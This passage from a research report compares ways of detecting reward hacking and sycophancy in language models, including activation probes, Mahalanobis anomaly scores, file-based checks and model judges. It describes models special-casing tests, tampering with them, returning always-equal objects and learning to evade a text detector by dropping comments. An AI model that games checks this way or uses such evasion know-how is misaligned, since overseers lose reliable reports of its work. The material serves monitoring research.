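Vennemeyer and colleagues' probe separates sycophantic from sincere replies with an AUROC of 0.97. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. By the same approximation as before, if that were the only difference between the replies, Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions would have an AUROC of about 0.52. The true figure could be higher, because the replies may also differ along directions that the probe ignores. Fitting the distance to the sincere replies in these datasets and scoring the sycophantic ones would measure it.

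### Errors the model knows about

The two useful rows of the table depend on the model having its own answer. If the user instead gives the opening year of an obscure bridge, and the model never learned that year, the claim conflicts with nothing the model knows. Agreeing with the user should then produce the same kind of activations whether the user is right or wrong. A probe couldn't separate the two cases either, except by learning facts about bridges that the model lacks.

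The same applies to a proof that divides by x. If the model detects that x might be zero but continues because graders usually accept the step, its activations may contain signs of both the problem and the decision to ignore it. If it doesn't detect the problem, its activations may represent an ordinary division, with nothing to mark the error that appears in the text.

In a middle case, the model is unsure of its answer but doesn't know that it's wrong. Uncertainty can leave a trace, which is probably much of what the early correctness probes detected. But an honest attempt at the same hard question would often leave the same trace, so an alarm based on uncertainty would flag both answers. That may help a user decide what to check, but it doesn't identify the exploit.

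Duszenko proposes that sycophancy leaves a trace because the model has to suppress an answer it knows. In all four models, probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences better than they distinguished sentences that committed the model to a correct answer. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in the Llama model but only 3 to 6 points in the others. Suppression would explain this, but so might vocabulary, since the word "user" appeared ten times as often in the Llama model's sycophantic anchors as in its correct ones.

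The sycophancy probes were mostly tested on the easier case, where the model could already answer correctly. Duszenko kept questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time without pressure, and Genadi and colleagues studied only answers that started out correct. Vennemeyer and colleagues required the model to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts. They dropped this filter for a harder test based on TruthfulQA, where pushing the model away from sycophantic agreement reduced it only from 49.8% to 45.3%. That test also had harder questions and prompts, so the missing filter may not fully explain the small reduction.

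Training might also make a known error harder to detect. Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on worked solutions and found that its accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily, perhaps because it was recalling solutions instead of working them out. A model rewarded for agreeing could similarly learn to agree without first working out its own answer. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it happens, a detector validated early in training could become less effective as the exploit becomes established.

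A developer could also have a stronger model read the proof, and that model's activations might reveal an error that the original model missed. But if the stronger model can recognise the error, the developer can also ask it to check the proof. An anomaly score would be worth computing only if it worked better than asking.

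## Do they catch special-casing of tests and other exploits in code?

Developers can check code in more ways than they can check an argument. They can run a program on inputs the model hasn't seen, search its text for the expected answers, or ask another model to review it. Activation monitors should be judged against all of these checks. Several such monitors detect coding exploits with AUROCs above 0.98, but they all learned from labelled examples. In the best comparison, a simple check of the finished files did almost as well.

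### What the labels record

A supervised probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, so its results depend on how researchers label them. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) labelled examples by which model produced them. They trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) for each of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the "hack" adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit flawed grading in everyday and coding tasks, and the "control" adapter on ordinary instructions.

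They ran both adapters on the same prompts, passed the activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders, and trained linear classifiers to tell which adapter had produced them. An answer's score is the classifiers' output averaged over its tokens and the four layers.

Using the same prompts rules out differences in topic, but the adapters differ in more than honesty. Each was trained on a dataset with its own typical length and phrasing, and its weights alter the activations even when the answer is honest. The classifiers could therefore do well by recognising the adapter. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that these labels identify the model variant, not what it did in a particular answer.

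Wilhelm and colleagues' experiment with mixed training data doesn't settle whether their classifier detects hacking or only recognises adapters. They trained further adapters on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking examples, and the average score rose with the percentage. A classifier that only recognised adapters would show the same trend, because an adapter trained on a 90% mixture resembles the hack adapter more than one trained on a 5% mixture does.

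They also compared the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of individual answers, using F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of exploits caught. On the hack adapters, F1 was 0.903 for Falcon, 0.961 for Llama and 0.784 for Qwen. These scores don't show that the monitor can tell an adapter's exploits from its honest answers, because a monitor that flagged every answer could score similarly. If a share q of the answers were exploits, its F1 would be 2q/(1 + q), which is 0.903 when q is 82% and 0.784 when q is 65%. Those shares are plausible for a model trained only on hacking examples.

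Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting attempts from a single model and labelling each one. The model, Qwen3 8B, made 173,561 attempts at programming-contest problems, with up to three turns in each to write code, see the test results, and revise its work. The prompts permitted shortcuts because only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts with a neutral prompt contained one. GPT-5.4 examined the final files of most attempts for tampering with tests, hard-coded outputs, special-casing, or other ways around the evaluation. A human check of 305 attempts, assisted by a language model, confirmed 97% of the labels.

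Their experiments also show why labels should record whether the model attempted a shortcut, not whether it succeeded. On problems where the model could edit the tests, they trained some monitors only on shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. When tested on all attempted shortcuts, the monitors that used internal states had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650, so most of them ranked shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. Training the same monitors on all attempted shortcuts raised their AUROCs to between 0.962 and 0.998.

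### Activations against the finished files

Jiang and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so they compared each exploit only with honest attempts at the same problem. Those attempts are close to matched controls, although length and style can still differ. Their best activation monitor scores every token the model writes and averages the eight highest scores. The table compares it with detectors that use only the text.

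| Detector | All problems | Model can edit the tests | Tests are read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Word frequencies | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3 8B, asked to judge | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Activations and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The read-only column is the better test of special-casing, because a model that can't change the tests can cheat only inside its own program. The activation monitor did very well there, but so did prompting Qwen3 8B to judge the work, which needed no labelled examples. Prompting took about 36 milliseconds, compared with 3 for the activation monitor, so the monitor's main advantage in this setting was speed. On problems with editable tests, prompting worked poorly and the file features did best. Nearly all the exploits there changed the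 tests, which a program can detect by comparing the files.

The file features also show that a text check needs the visible tests to find special-casing when the model can't edit them. The fifteen features based on code structure had an AUROC of 0.988 on their own when the model could edit the tests, but 0.500 when the tests were read-only. Adding seven features based on the visible tests' inputs and outputs raised the read-only figure to 0.973. A special-cased program can look conventional, but software that has the tests can find much of the special-casing in its text by string matching.

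String matching is enough to catch the crudest exploits. Suppose a faulty checker accepts a wrong number that appears in the prompt, and a model learns during training to copy that number. A probe could learn to recognise the copying, but comparing the answer with the prompt would catch every case. Crude exploits may also be the most likely to emerge, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already tries occasionally.

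Text detectors differ in how easily a model can learn to evade them. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model with a penalty from the word-frequency detector, that detector's AUROC on solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and 339 of 344 shortcuts scored below 0.5. The activation monitor, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. When the penalty was based on all 22 file features, the model did not learn to evade it in the same number of steps. The word-frequency detector had apparently relied on comments, which a shortcut doesn't need, while the file features included the test values that a hard-coded answer has to contain.

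### Exploits that nobody has labelled

Supervised monitors can be less reliable on exploits missing from their training data, so an anomaly detector might help there. When Jiang and colleagues left one kind of shortcut at a time out of training, their monitors detected unfamiliar shortcuts inside the program with an AUROC of 0.99, but test tampering with an AUROC of only 0.76 to 0.82. In a different coding environment, one version of the activation monitor reached 0.917, while the version that had done best in the original environment fell to 0.634.

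Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tried to build a monitor before the model had started to cheat. Their starting model, GPT-OSS-20B, almost never exploited the grader. They had another language model write some solutions that used an exploit, some that considered one but rejected it, and some that never considered one. They recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it processed these texts, then trained a monitor on the activations, with labels for the passages that planned or carried out an exploit.

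They then applied the monitor, unchanged, to a later version of the model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. In one common exploit, the program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison in the tests succeeds. The monitor identified the tokens involved in hacking with an AUROC of 0.995. Among 553 responses, it flagged every hacked one, plus 14 that the rules for labelling final answers had classed as honest. A language-model judge had marked hacking-related passages in ten of those 14. In one of the ten, the model committed to an exploit, but the response ended before the model wrote any code.

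The solutions that reject an exploit are useful controls because they share its vocabulary, so a monitor that responded to any mention of cheating would flag them too. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu already knew which exploits to write about. Their result shows that a monitor can be ready for a model's first use of a known exploit, which is easier than detecting an exploit that nobody has thought of.

They also trained a version without labels. It compresses the activations up to token t into a short vector z(t), and a second network T tries to predict the next vector from the current one. Training minimises the average of

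‖T(z(t)) − z(t+1)‖₁

This is the sum of the absolute errors in the prediction. They grouped the resulting vectors into clusters. In one response, mathematical reasoning, thinking about the evaluator, and writing the exploit fell into separate clusters. On average across hacked responses, the vectors also moved towards clusters associated with hacking before the first token labelled as hacking.

This is a promising sign that the exploit leaves a pattern in the activations that an algorithm can find without labels. But the clusters are not an anomaly score. The training texts included written exploits, and a person or language model had to identify which clusters were associated with hacking. Ustaomeroglu and Qu say they have not evaluated the unlabelled version as a monitor. The prediction error could serve as an anomaly score, but a model that has practised an exploit for hundreds of training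 steps may carry it out quite predictably.

### A few tokens in a long transcript

The decision to cheat can take up a very small part of an agent's work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5 27B working on coding tasks whose tests had been corrupted so that no honest solution could pass. The transcripts averaged about 80,000 tokens, and 42 ended in a successful hack. Averaging over a whole transcript could therefore hide that decision even more than averaging over a proof hides a false step.

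Meek and colleagues used a language model to label sentences in which the agent planned a hack or declined to. To build a difference-in-means probe, they took the average activation for each type of sentence and subtracted the average for the rest of the transcript, which gave one direction for hacking and one for declining. They then scaled both directions to the same length and subtracted the declining direction from the hacking direction.

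Declining is a good control because hacking and declining sentences both tend to appear when the agent is deciding how to finish. The original hacking and declining directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, and Meek and colleagues found that the part they shared closely matched a direction for nearing the end of a stretch of reasoning. A detector that compared hacking only with ordinary reasoning could have picked up this shared part and flagged honest decisions to finish. An anomaly detector could flag them too, because it has no declining sentences to subtract.

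The probe's highest value over the last few tokens predicted a coming hack better than the average did. The other activation monitors for coding exploits don't rely on an overall average either. Jiang and colleagues' best monitor uses the eight highest-scoring tokens, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's flags a response when at least 20 tokens score above 0.7. An unsupervised score could use the same approach, though taking the maximum over 80,000 tokens also creates many chances for a false alarm from text that is odd but honest.

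Two experiments suggest that the probe's direction represents more than the appearance of coding tasks. When Meek and colleagues capped the model's activations along this direction, its hacking rate fell from 27% to between 0% and 10%, depending on the cap. Its success on uncorrupted versions of the tasks barely changed.

In the other experiment, they had the model write short stories while they pushed its activations towards hacking. In one story, a customer returns a stereo that broke just after its warranty ended, and an agent asks whether the damage happened in the post. The push raised the share of samples in which the customer lied from 45% to 90%. Some other stories changed little, and each figure comes from only 20 samples. Still, the direction seems to have some connection with dishonesty outside code.

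### Reasoning or actions?

Activation monitors usually process the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, so a high score doesn't show which of them revealed the exploit. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, examined this question with a detector that uses only text, not the agent's activations. They trained a small 14-million-parameter encoder on transcripts from Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark in which agents solve command-line tasks and sometimes cheat the program that checks their work.

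It turns each transcript a into a vector f(a) of length 1. Each transcript also has a list R(a) of three labels, which record whether the agent earned the reward, whether it hacked, and whether its prompt had told it to hack. For each pair of transcripts, training minimises

(‖f(a) − f(b)‖ − 2‖R(a) − R(b)‖₁ / 3)²

Transcripts with the same labels therefore end up close together and those with different labels far apart. A logistic regression on the vectors then predicts whether the agent hacked. Because the labels determine the distances, the method isn't an unsupervised anomaly detector.

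Terminal-Wrench obtained its hacks by instructing agents to cheat, which is a serious problem for testing detectors. A classifier that only counted words in the first two steps of a transcript could detect the hacks with an AUROC of about 0.97. Terminal-Wrench also includes versions in which a language model removed the instructions and rewrote the agents' messages. Belenky and colleagues found that 1,246 of the 3,632 rewritten transcripts still seemed to mention the assignment, for example by describing the agent as an authorised "Red Team" tester, and removed them before training. An anomaly detector fitted to ordinary transcripts might also have done very well on the original data without detecting any cheating.

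They then removed the agents' reasoning and kept the commands and their output. The table shows the AUROC and, in brackets, the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate. The last row gives the benchmark's own results for language-model judges.

| Detector | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained with reasoning | 0.9467 (83%) | 0.6213 (9%) |
| Encoder trained without reasoning | – | 0.7631 (23%) |
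| Language-model judges | 0.9474 (62%) | 0.9168 (44%) |

The first row shows that the encoder had learned to depend on the reasoning. The second shows that the actions contain some signal, which Belenky and colleagues describe as real but weak. The judges' results suggest the signal is stronger, and that the small encoder couldn't extract most of it. The comparison isn't exact, because the judges only had to separate hacks from ordinary successful runs, while the encoder's honest examples also included agents that had been told to hack.

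The encoder trained without reasoning mostly caught agents that inspected the checking program, such as by searching for files with "check" or "verify" in their names. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing, opening and searching files, which honest agents do all the time. An anomaly score computed from the same actions would probably miss them too, because each step is common. To catch such a hack, a detector would have to represent how the steps combine to produce a false solution, as a capable judge might.

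The reasoning signal depended partly on wording. Belenky and colleagues took 30 hacks that the full encoder had caught and had a language model rewrite the suspicious reasoning in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged. The encoder still caught 23, but its average probability of hacking fell from 0.89 to 0.62. In a short artificial text, changing one token raised its probability of hacking from 0.003 to 0.877.

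Agents that were told to hack but weren't recorded as hacking are a harder control than ordinary successful runs. When Belenky and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge these agents' transcripts, the median suspicion score was 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary runs. They treat these agents as having refused, and conclude that the judge was responding to the adversarial language around the task. But the benchmark also puts unrewarded attempts in this group, so some of these agents may have tried to cheat and failed. If so, the judge would have correctly flagged cheating that the benchmark mislabeled. The same confusion between cheating and succeeding spoiled some of Jiang and colleagues' monitors.

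### Judges that compare conversations

A judge can also look for anomalies by reading several conversations and picking out the odd ones. Deshpande and colleagues tested this with their TRACE benchmark, which covers 54 kinds of exploit and contains 517 conversations, 249 of them honest. The judges were language models that read the text and had no access to activations.

The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare ten. The paper gives its measure as macro F1, the average of the F1 for exploits and the F1 for honest conversations, although it also describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected. Labeling each conversation by coin flip would score about 50% over the whole benchmark, so the judges did very badly on single conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 was right whenever it flagged an exploit but missed most of them, and comparing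 ten conversations raised its score by 34 points.

The other conversations in a group work a little like a reference set, and the judges were better at naming the type of exploit when more of the group was honest. This fits the idea that exploits are easier to recognise when they are rare. However, these judges had a general understanding of programming and cheating, which a distance score lacks.

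The judges' scores for naming the type of exploit were between 0.6 and 0.95 for exploits that TRACE calls syntactic, such as changing tests or targeting particular ones, and between 0 and 0.4 for those it calls semantic, such as style manipulation and leaked information. TRACE uses the two terms almost the opposite way from this report, so these figures don't show that judges fail on semantic exploits as defined here. The judges did comparatively well on special-casing. A common mistake was to accept flawed work because the user in the conversation had accepted it.

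These results are for models available in January 2026, so current judges probably do better. The advantage of comparing conversations may also have changed, since much of it came from correcting judges that raised too few alarms.

### The missing unsupervised test

None of these studies tests whether an unsupervised activation score can detect special-casing or any other coding exploit. Meek and colleagues compute a Mahalanobis distance from the activations of hacked transcripts, but they use it to measure how far their interventions push the model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the Cluster Separation Index as a way to flag outliers, but Miao and colleagues developed that index, an early InfoRM indicator, on chat answers. The closest result for code is the tiny gain that Feng and colleagues' combined monitor showed on insecure code, which isn't necessarily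 a reward exploit.

The supervised activation monitor's AUROC of 0.997 on read-only tests allows a rough estimate for Mahalanobis distance. If that score came from a shift along only one of 4,096 directions, the calculation used earlier for sycophancy would give Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of about 0.55. The real figure could be considerably higher, because a long table of expected answers probably changes the activations in many directions. Such a table would also be easy to find by searching the program for the test values.

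Researchers could test this directly with Jiang and colleagues' public dataset. They could run the attempts through Qwen3 8B, fit a Mahalanobis distance to honest attempts at some of the problems, and then compare exploits with honest attempts within each remaining problem. The comparison needs to be within problems because agents cheat more when the work is hard. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in text-based games and found that most of the models tested used them more often as the games got harder. In a comparison across problems, a score could therefore do well just by detecting difficulty, as some correctness probes may have done.

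The test should also include versions of the programs without comments, and separate results for special-casing and test tampering. For special-casing, the figures to beat are 0.973 from the file features, which needed labels, and 0.995 from asking the model, which didn't.

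## What helps a detector catch semantic exploits, and how many of its alarms are real?

If Mahalanobis distance did badly in such a test, a developer could try to improve it by using features closer to the fault, adding a few known exploits, or combining the distance with a different kind of score. Some evidence supports each option, though most of it comes from surface exploits, robots and photographs.

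### Features tied to exploits

InfoRM's bottleneck is designed to remove irrelevant features while the reward model trains. With sparse autoencoders, developers can instead pick out the relevant features after training, without changing the model.

*IR³* compares a model from before preference training with the same model from after it. A small network receives five answers to a prompt, four from the original model and one from the trained model, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest reward R. Up to a constant for each prompt, the ideal solution is

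R(answer) = log [ p_after(answer) / p_before(answer) ]

The reward R is high for answers that training made more likely, even if people often write such things. This matters for semantic exploits such as agreeing with a mistaken user, which may already be common in human text and still become more common through training. Computing R requires no labelled exploits. But training also makes good answers more likely, so a high R could indicate either an exploit or an improvement.

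Labels come in at the next step. An SAE trained on the network's last internal vector splits the reward into a sum of contributions, one per unit. The developers then take roughly 100 to 500 answers known to be hacked and calculate, for each unit,

(average contribution on hacked answers − average on ordinary answers) / standard deviation on ordinary answers

The hacking score for a new answer is the combined contribution of the units that score above 2 and raise the reward on hacked answers. The table gives AUROCs.

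| Exploit | Original reward as the score | Simple heuristic | Selected SAE units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising a proxy for a known reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Needless refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The selected units did better than the simple alternatives in every case. But the units for padding responded to things like restatement and unnecessary caveats, and the units for refusals responded to stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. These are surface exploits, and length alone reached 0.79 on padding. The paper mentions sycophancy and tampering with tests as forms of reward hacking, but its experiments include neither. Its abstract gives a precision above 90%, which none of its tables reports.

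The developers also used the hacking score as a penalty in further training, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%. Once a score is used as a training target, it is no longer independent evidence that the model behaves well.

Song and colleagues studied a semantic fault. They chose their SAE units by comparing wrong mathematical steps that received high scores with all other steps. To remove a unit's influence, they computed the reward with the unit set to each of its usual values, then averaged these rewards, weighting each by how often that value occurs.

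This lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and barely affected normal steps, while changing random units had almost no effect. Across six pairings of a language model with a reward model, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. The units therefore seem to be related to undeserved scores, but the method is unproven as a way to detect them. Song and colleagues report no AUROC, and a drop of 0.04 would leave the impossible inequality described earlier with a score of about 0.93.

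The comparison also doesn't control for score. Every hacked step had a high score, but the comparison group included low-scoring steps, so a unit that marks good reasoning could pass the selection test just by being common in high-scoring steps. Comparing wrong and right steps with similarly high scores would avoid this.

The labels may be unreliable too. The appendix presents two further solutions as examples of hacking, but both are correct as printed. One supposedly contains a sign error that changes the answer from −256 to 256, but the printed solution has the right sign and ends with −256. If the labels used to select units contain similar mistakes, some of the units may be only weakly related to errors.

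Both methods find their features by looking at known exploits, which makes them supervised. *IR³* acknowledges that this limits its use on hacking that nobody anticipated.

### Learning from a few failures

Robotics offers a direct test of adding known failures to a distance score. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, monitored vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Some of their baselines, following *SAFE* (2025), an earlier failure detector for such models, use the score

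s(x) = distance to successes − distance to failures

A made-up example shows what the subtraction changes for reward exploits, with honest answers as the successes and known exploits as the failures.

| Answer | Distance to honest answers | Distance to known exploits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest answer | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Exploit of a known kind | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Honest but very unusual proof | 30 | 31 | −1 |
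| Exploit of a new kind | 30 | 31 | −1 |

Plain distance ranks the unusual proof as far more suspicious than the known exploit. The difference corrects this but misses the new exploit, because that exploit resembles neither group.

The subtraction can greatly reduce dilution as well. If both groups have the same covariance Σ and means μ_S and μ_F, the squared distances give

D_S²(x) − D_F²(x) = 2(μ_F − μ_S)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

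The squared terms cancel, which leaves a score along a single direction. This is a linear classifier, so adding failures in this way turns the anomaly detector into a supervised probe.

We can estimate how many failures it needs. Suppose the exploits shift one of d directions by δ standard deviations, the honest distribution is known exactly, and N exploits are available to estimate μ_F. Then, approximately,

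AUROC ≈ Φ(δ² / √(2δ² + 2d/N))

With δ = 3 and d = 4,096, plain Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.53. Five known exploits raise it only to 0.59, but 50 raise it to 0.75 and 500 to 0.94. For a new exploit that shifts features in a different direction, the expected AUROC is about 0.5, no matter how many known exploits the developer has.

The contrast worked much better on tasks used in training than on new ones. Park and colleagues trained their detectors on successful and failed runs from some tasks, then tested them on those tasks and on others. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, for the Mahalanobis version and for their own detector, a small neural network trained on the same labels.

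| Robot model and benchmark | Mahalanobis contrast, familiar tasks | Mahalanobis contrast, new tasks | Neural network, familiar tasks | Neural network, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 67.0% | 51.3% | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| π0, LIBERO | 78.8% | 63.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 63.7% | 61.1% | 85.6% | 71.3% |

On OpenVLA's new tasks, the contrast was hardly better than guessing. *SAFE* had found a similar drop across four pairings of model and benchmark, including the first two in the table. Its average AUROC fell from 0.803 on familiar tasks to 0.675 on new ones. Both studies fit a separate covariance to the failures, which is hard with few examples and may bring back some of the noise that the subtraction should cancel. Both also give the failures to every distance method in their main comparisons, so the results don't show how much the failures helped.

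The neural network's success on new tasks is encouraging, but new tasks can involve the same kinds of failure. Robots miss grasps and drop objects in many tasks, and in *SAFE*'s maps of one model's activations, failures from different tasks fell in the same region. Jiang and colleagues' experiment is a closer parallel for exploits because it left one kind of shortcut out of training. Their monitors still caught new shortcuts inside the program but did much worse on test tampering.

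### Combining different scores

A developer trying to catch unknown exploits has no examples of them, but can still combine scores if they choose the scores and weights without using labelled exploits.

CORE, the image detector described earlier, needs no examples of outliers. Yang and colleagues use normal images to put two scores on a common scale, then add them. One is a confidence score, and the other is a score for the residual that the classifier ignores. The sum's average AUROC was about 0.04 higher than either score's alone.

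Combining the two scores helps more when their errors overlap less. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.80 and follows bell curves of equal width. Their sum has an AUROC of about 0.85 if their correlation is 0.3, but only 0.82 if it is 0.75. Yang and colleagues report the correlation between CORE's two scores for two tests, 0.30 in one and 0.40 in the other. Adding a second score that is pure noise would lower the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72.

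That risk is relevant to semantic exploits. When the reference set was CIFAR-100 and the outliers were the very similar photographs of CIFAR-10, CORE scored 0.774 with one network, while confidence alone scored 0.792. With a different network and the similar ImageNet classes in SSB-Hard, combining raised the score from 0.791 to 0.831. Yang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, however. A false proof may be much closer to a correct one than any of these photographs are to each other.

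*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores to monitor robots, without using any examples of failure. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the model's last-layer features from its training data. The second measures how much successive plans disagree. A robot plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the plans overlap, and large disagreements in the overlap suggest that something is wrong. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

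Performance here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most failures with few false alarms. On a drawer task with one robot model, the distance scored 0.90, plan consistency 0.83 and the combination 0.91. On a kitchen task with another model, the distance scored 0.62, plan consistency 0.99 and the combination 0.74. Combining the scores protects a developer who can't tell in advance which one will work, but the weaker score may add false alarms.

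Seligmann and colleagues note that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans may both look normal. This failure is the closest robotic equivalent of a semantic exploit. They suggest adding a vision-language model that can judge whether the robot is doing the task.

### When exploits are rare

Even a detector with a good AUROC can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are exploits, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest outputs, or 495. If it also catches 83 of the exploits, about 14% of its 578 alarms are real. If it catches 23, about 4% of its 518 alarms are real.

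Belenky and colleagues' text encoder had these true-positive rates, 0.83 when it could use an agent's written reasoning and 0.23 when it was trained without it. The general formula, for a share q of exploits, is

share of alarms that are real = q × TPR / (q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR)

The next table keeps the false-positive rate at 5% and varies q. The last row uses the cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

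| Share of outputs that are exploits | Real alarms at a TPR of 0.83 | Real alarms at a TPR of 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 4% |
| 18.6% | 79% | 51% |

The same detector could therefore be reliable on one model but raise too many false alarms to be useful on another. Precision measured on a test set where a third or half of the examples are exploits is a poor guide to precision in a system where 1% are.

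With a stricter threshold, a strong detector catches fewer exploits, but a larger share of its alarms are real. If 1% of outputs are exploits, and the scores for exploits and for normal outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the detector that now has a TPR of 0.83 would catch roughly half the exploits at a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, and about half its alarms would be real. The weaker detector would catch almost no exploits at a threshold strict enough to make half its alarms real.

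Longer transcripts are more likely to trigger a false alarm if the detector checks every step. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, an honest transcript with 1,000 independent steps would have a 63% chance of at least one alarm. The threshold therefore has to be set using the highest score in each transcript.

### Honest but unusual work

An anomaly detector's false alarms are concentrated on honest work that is rare in its reference set, which could include a proof by a novel method, a program in an uncommon style, or a legitimate table of constants. *SAFE* similarly objects to anomaly detection for general-purpose robots because an unfamiliar task shouldn't count as a failure.

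An overall false-positive rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate on original work. Suppose 2% of honest work is highly original and the detector flags 60% of it. The overall rate is still 5% if the detector flags about 3.9% of the rest. Most users would then have about one in 26 honest answers flagged, while a mathematician working on new methods would have three in five flagged. If original work grew to 20% of honest work, the overall false-positive rate would rise to about 15%. If the detector catches 83% of exploits and 1% of outputs are exploits, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 14% to about 5%.

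Statistical calibration doesn't eliminate false alarms on unusual honest work. The three robot monitors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses a sample of successful runs to limit how often a monitor flags a new success. That limit is guaranteed only if the new runs come from the same distribution as the sample, and unusual honest work often doesn't.

A developer can add examples of the unusual work to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with 20 Swahili conversations. This works for a language or a coding style, because more examples are easy to get. But a new proof method may have only one example, and somebody must check that proof before adding it.

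### A cheap filter and a careful reader

A detector could still be a useful first filter if only 14% of its alarms are real. Suppose each of the 10,000 outputs is a proof that takes an expert an hour to check. Reading proofs at random would take about 100 hours per exploit found. Reading only the 578 that the stronger detector flags would take about 7 hours per exploit, and reading only the 518 that the weaker one flags would take about 23.

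The reader sees only the proofs the detector flags, so even a perfect reader would miss 17 of the 100 exploits with the stronger detector and 77 with the weaker one. These misses are also hard to measure. With the stronger detector, a random sample of 500 unflagged proofs would contain, on average, less than one of the 17.

An imperfect reader adds its own errors. Suppose it recognises 90% of the exploits it sees and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest proofs. After the stronger filter, it would confirm about 75 exploits and reject 10 honest proofs, so 88% of the final alarms would be real. But the filter tends to select unusual proofs, which are also the hardest to judge. If the reader wrongly rejected 20% of the honest proofs it received, it would reject 99 of them, and only 43% of the final alarms would be real.

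Whether the filter is worth using depends on how long a model takes to judge each attempt. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on code, Qwen3 8B took about 36 milliseconds per attempt, so it could check 10,000 attempts one after another in about six minutes. Where tests were read-only and the model judged well, a developer could have it judge every attempt.

With robots, speed matters more. A slower model improves on a fast detector only if it is better at recognising failures. Park and colleagues compared their neural network with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that watched the robot and judged whether it was failing. The vision-language model took 2.3 seconds per step, against a thousandth of a second for the network, and was less accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 71.2% against 84.3%. However, Park and colleagues counted a run as failed if the vision-language model judged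 even one frame to be a failure, so its occasional mistakes would have accumulated over long runs.
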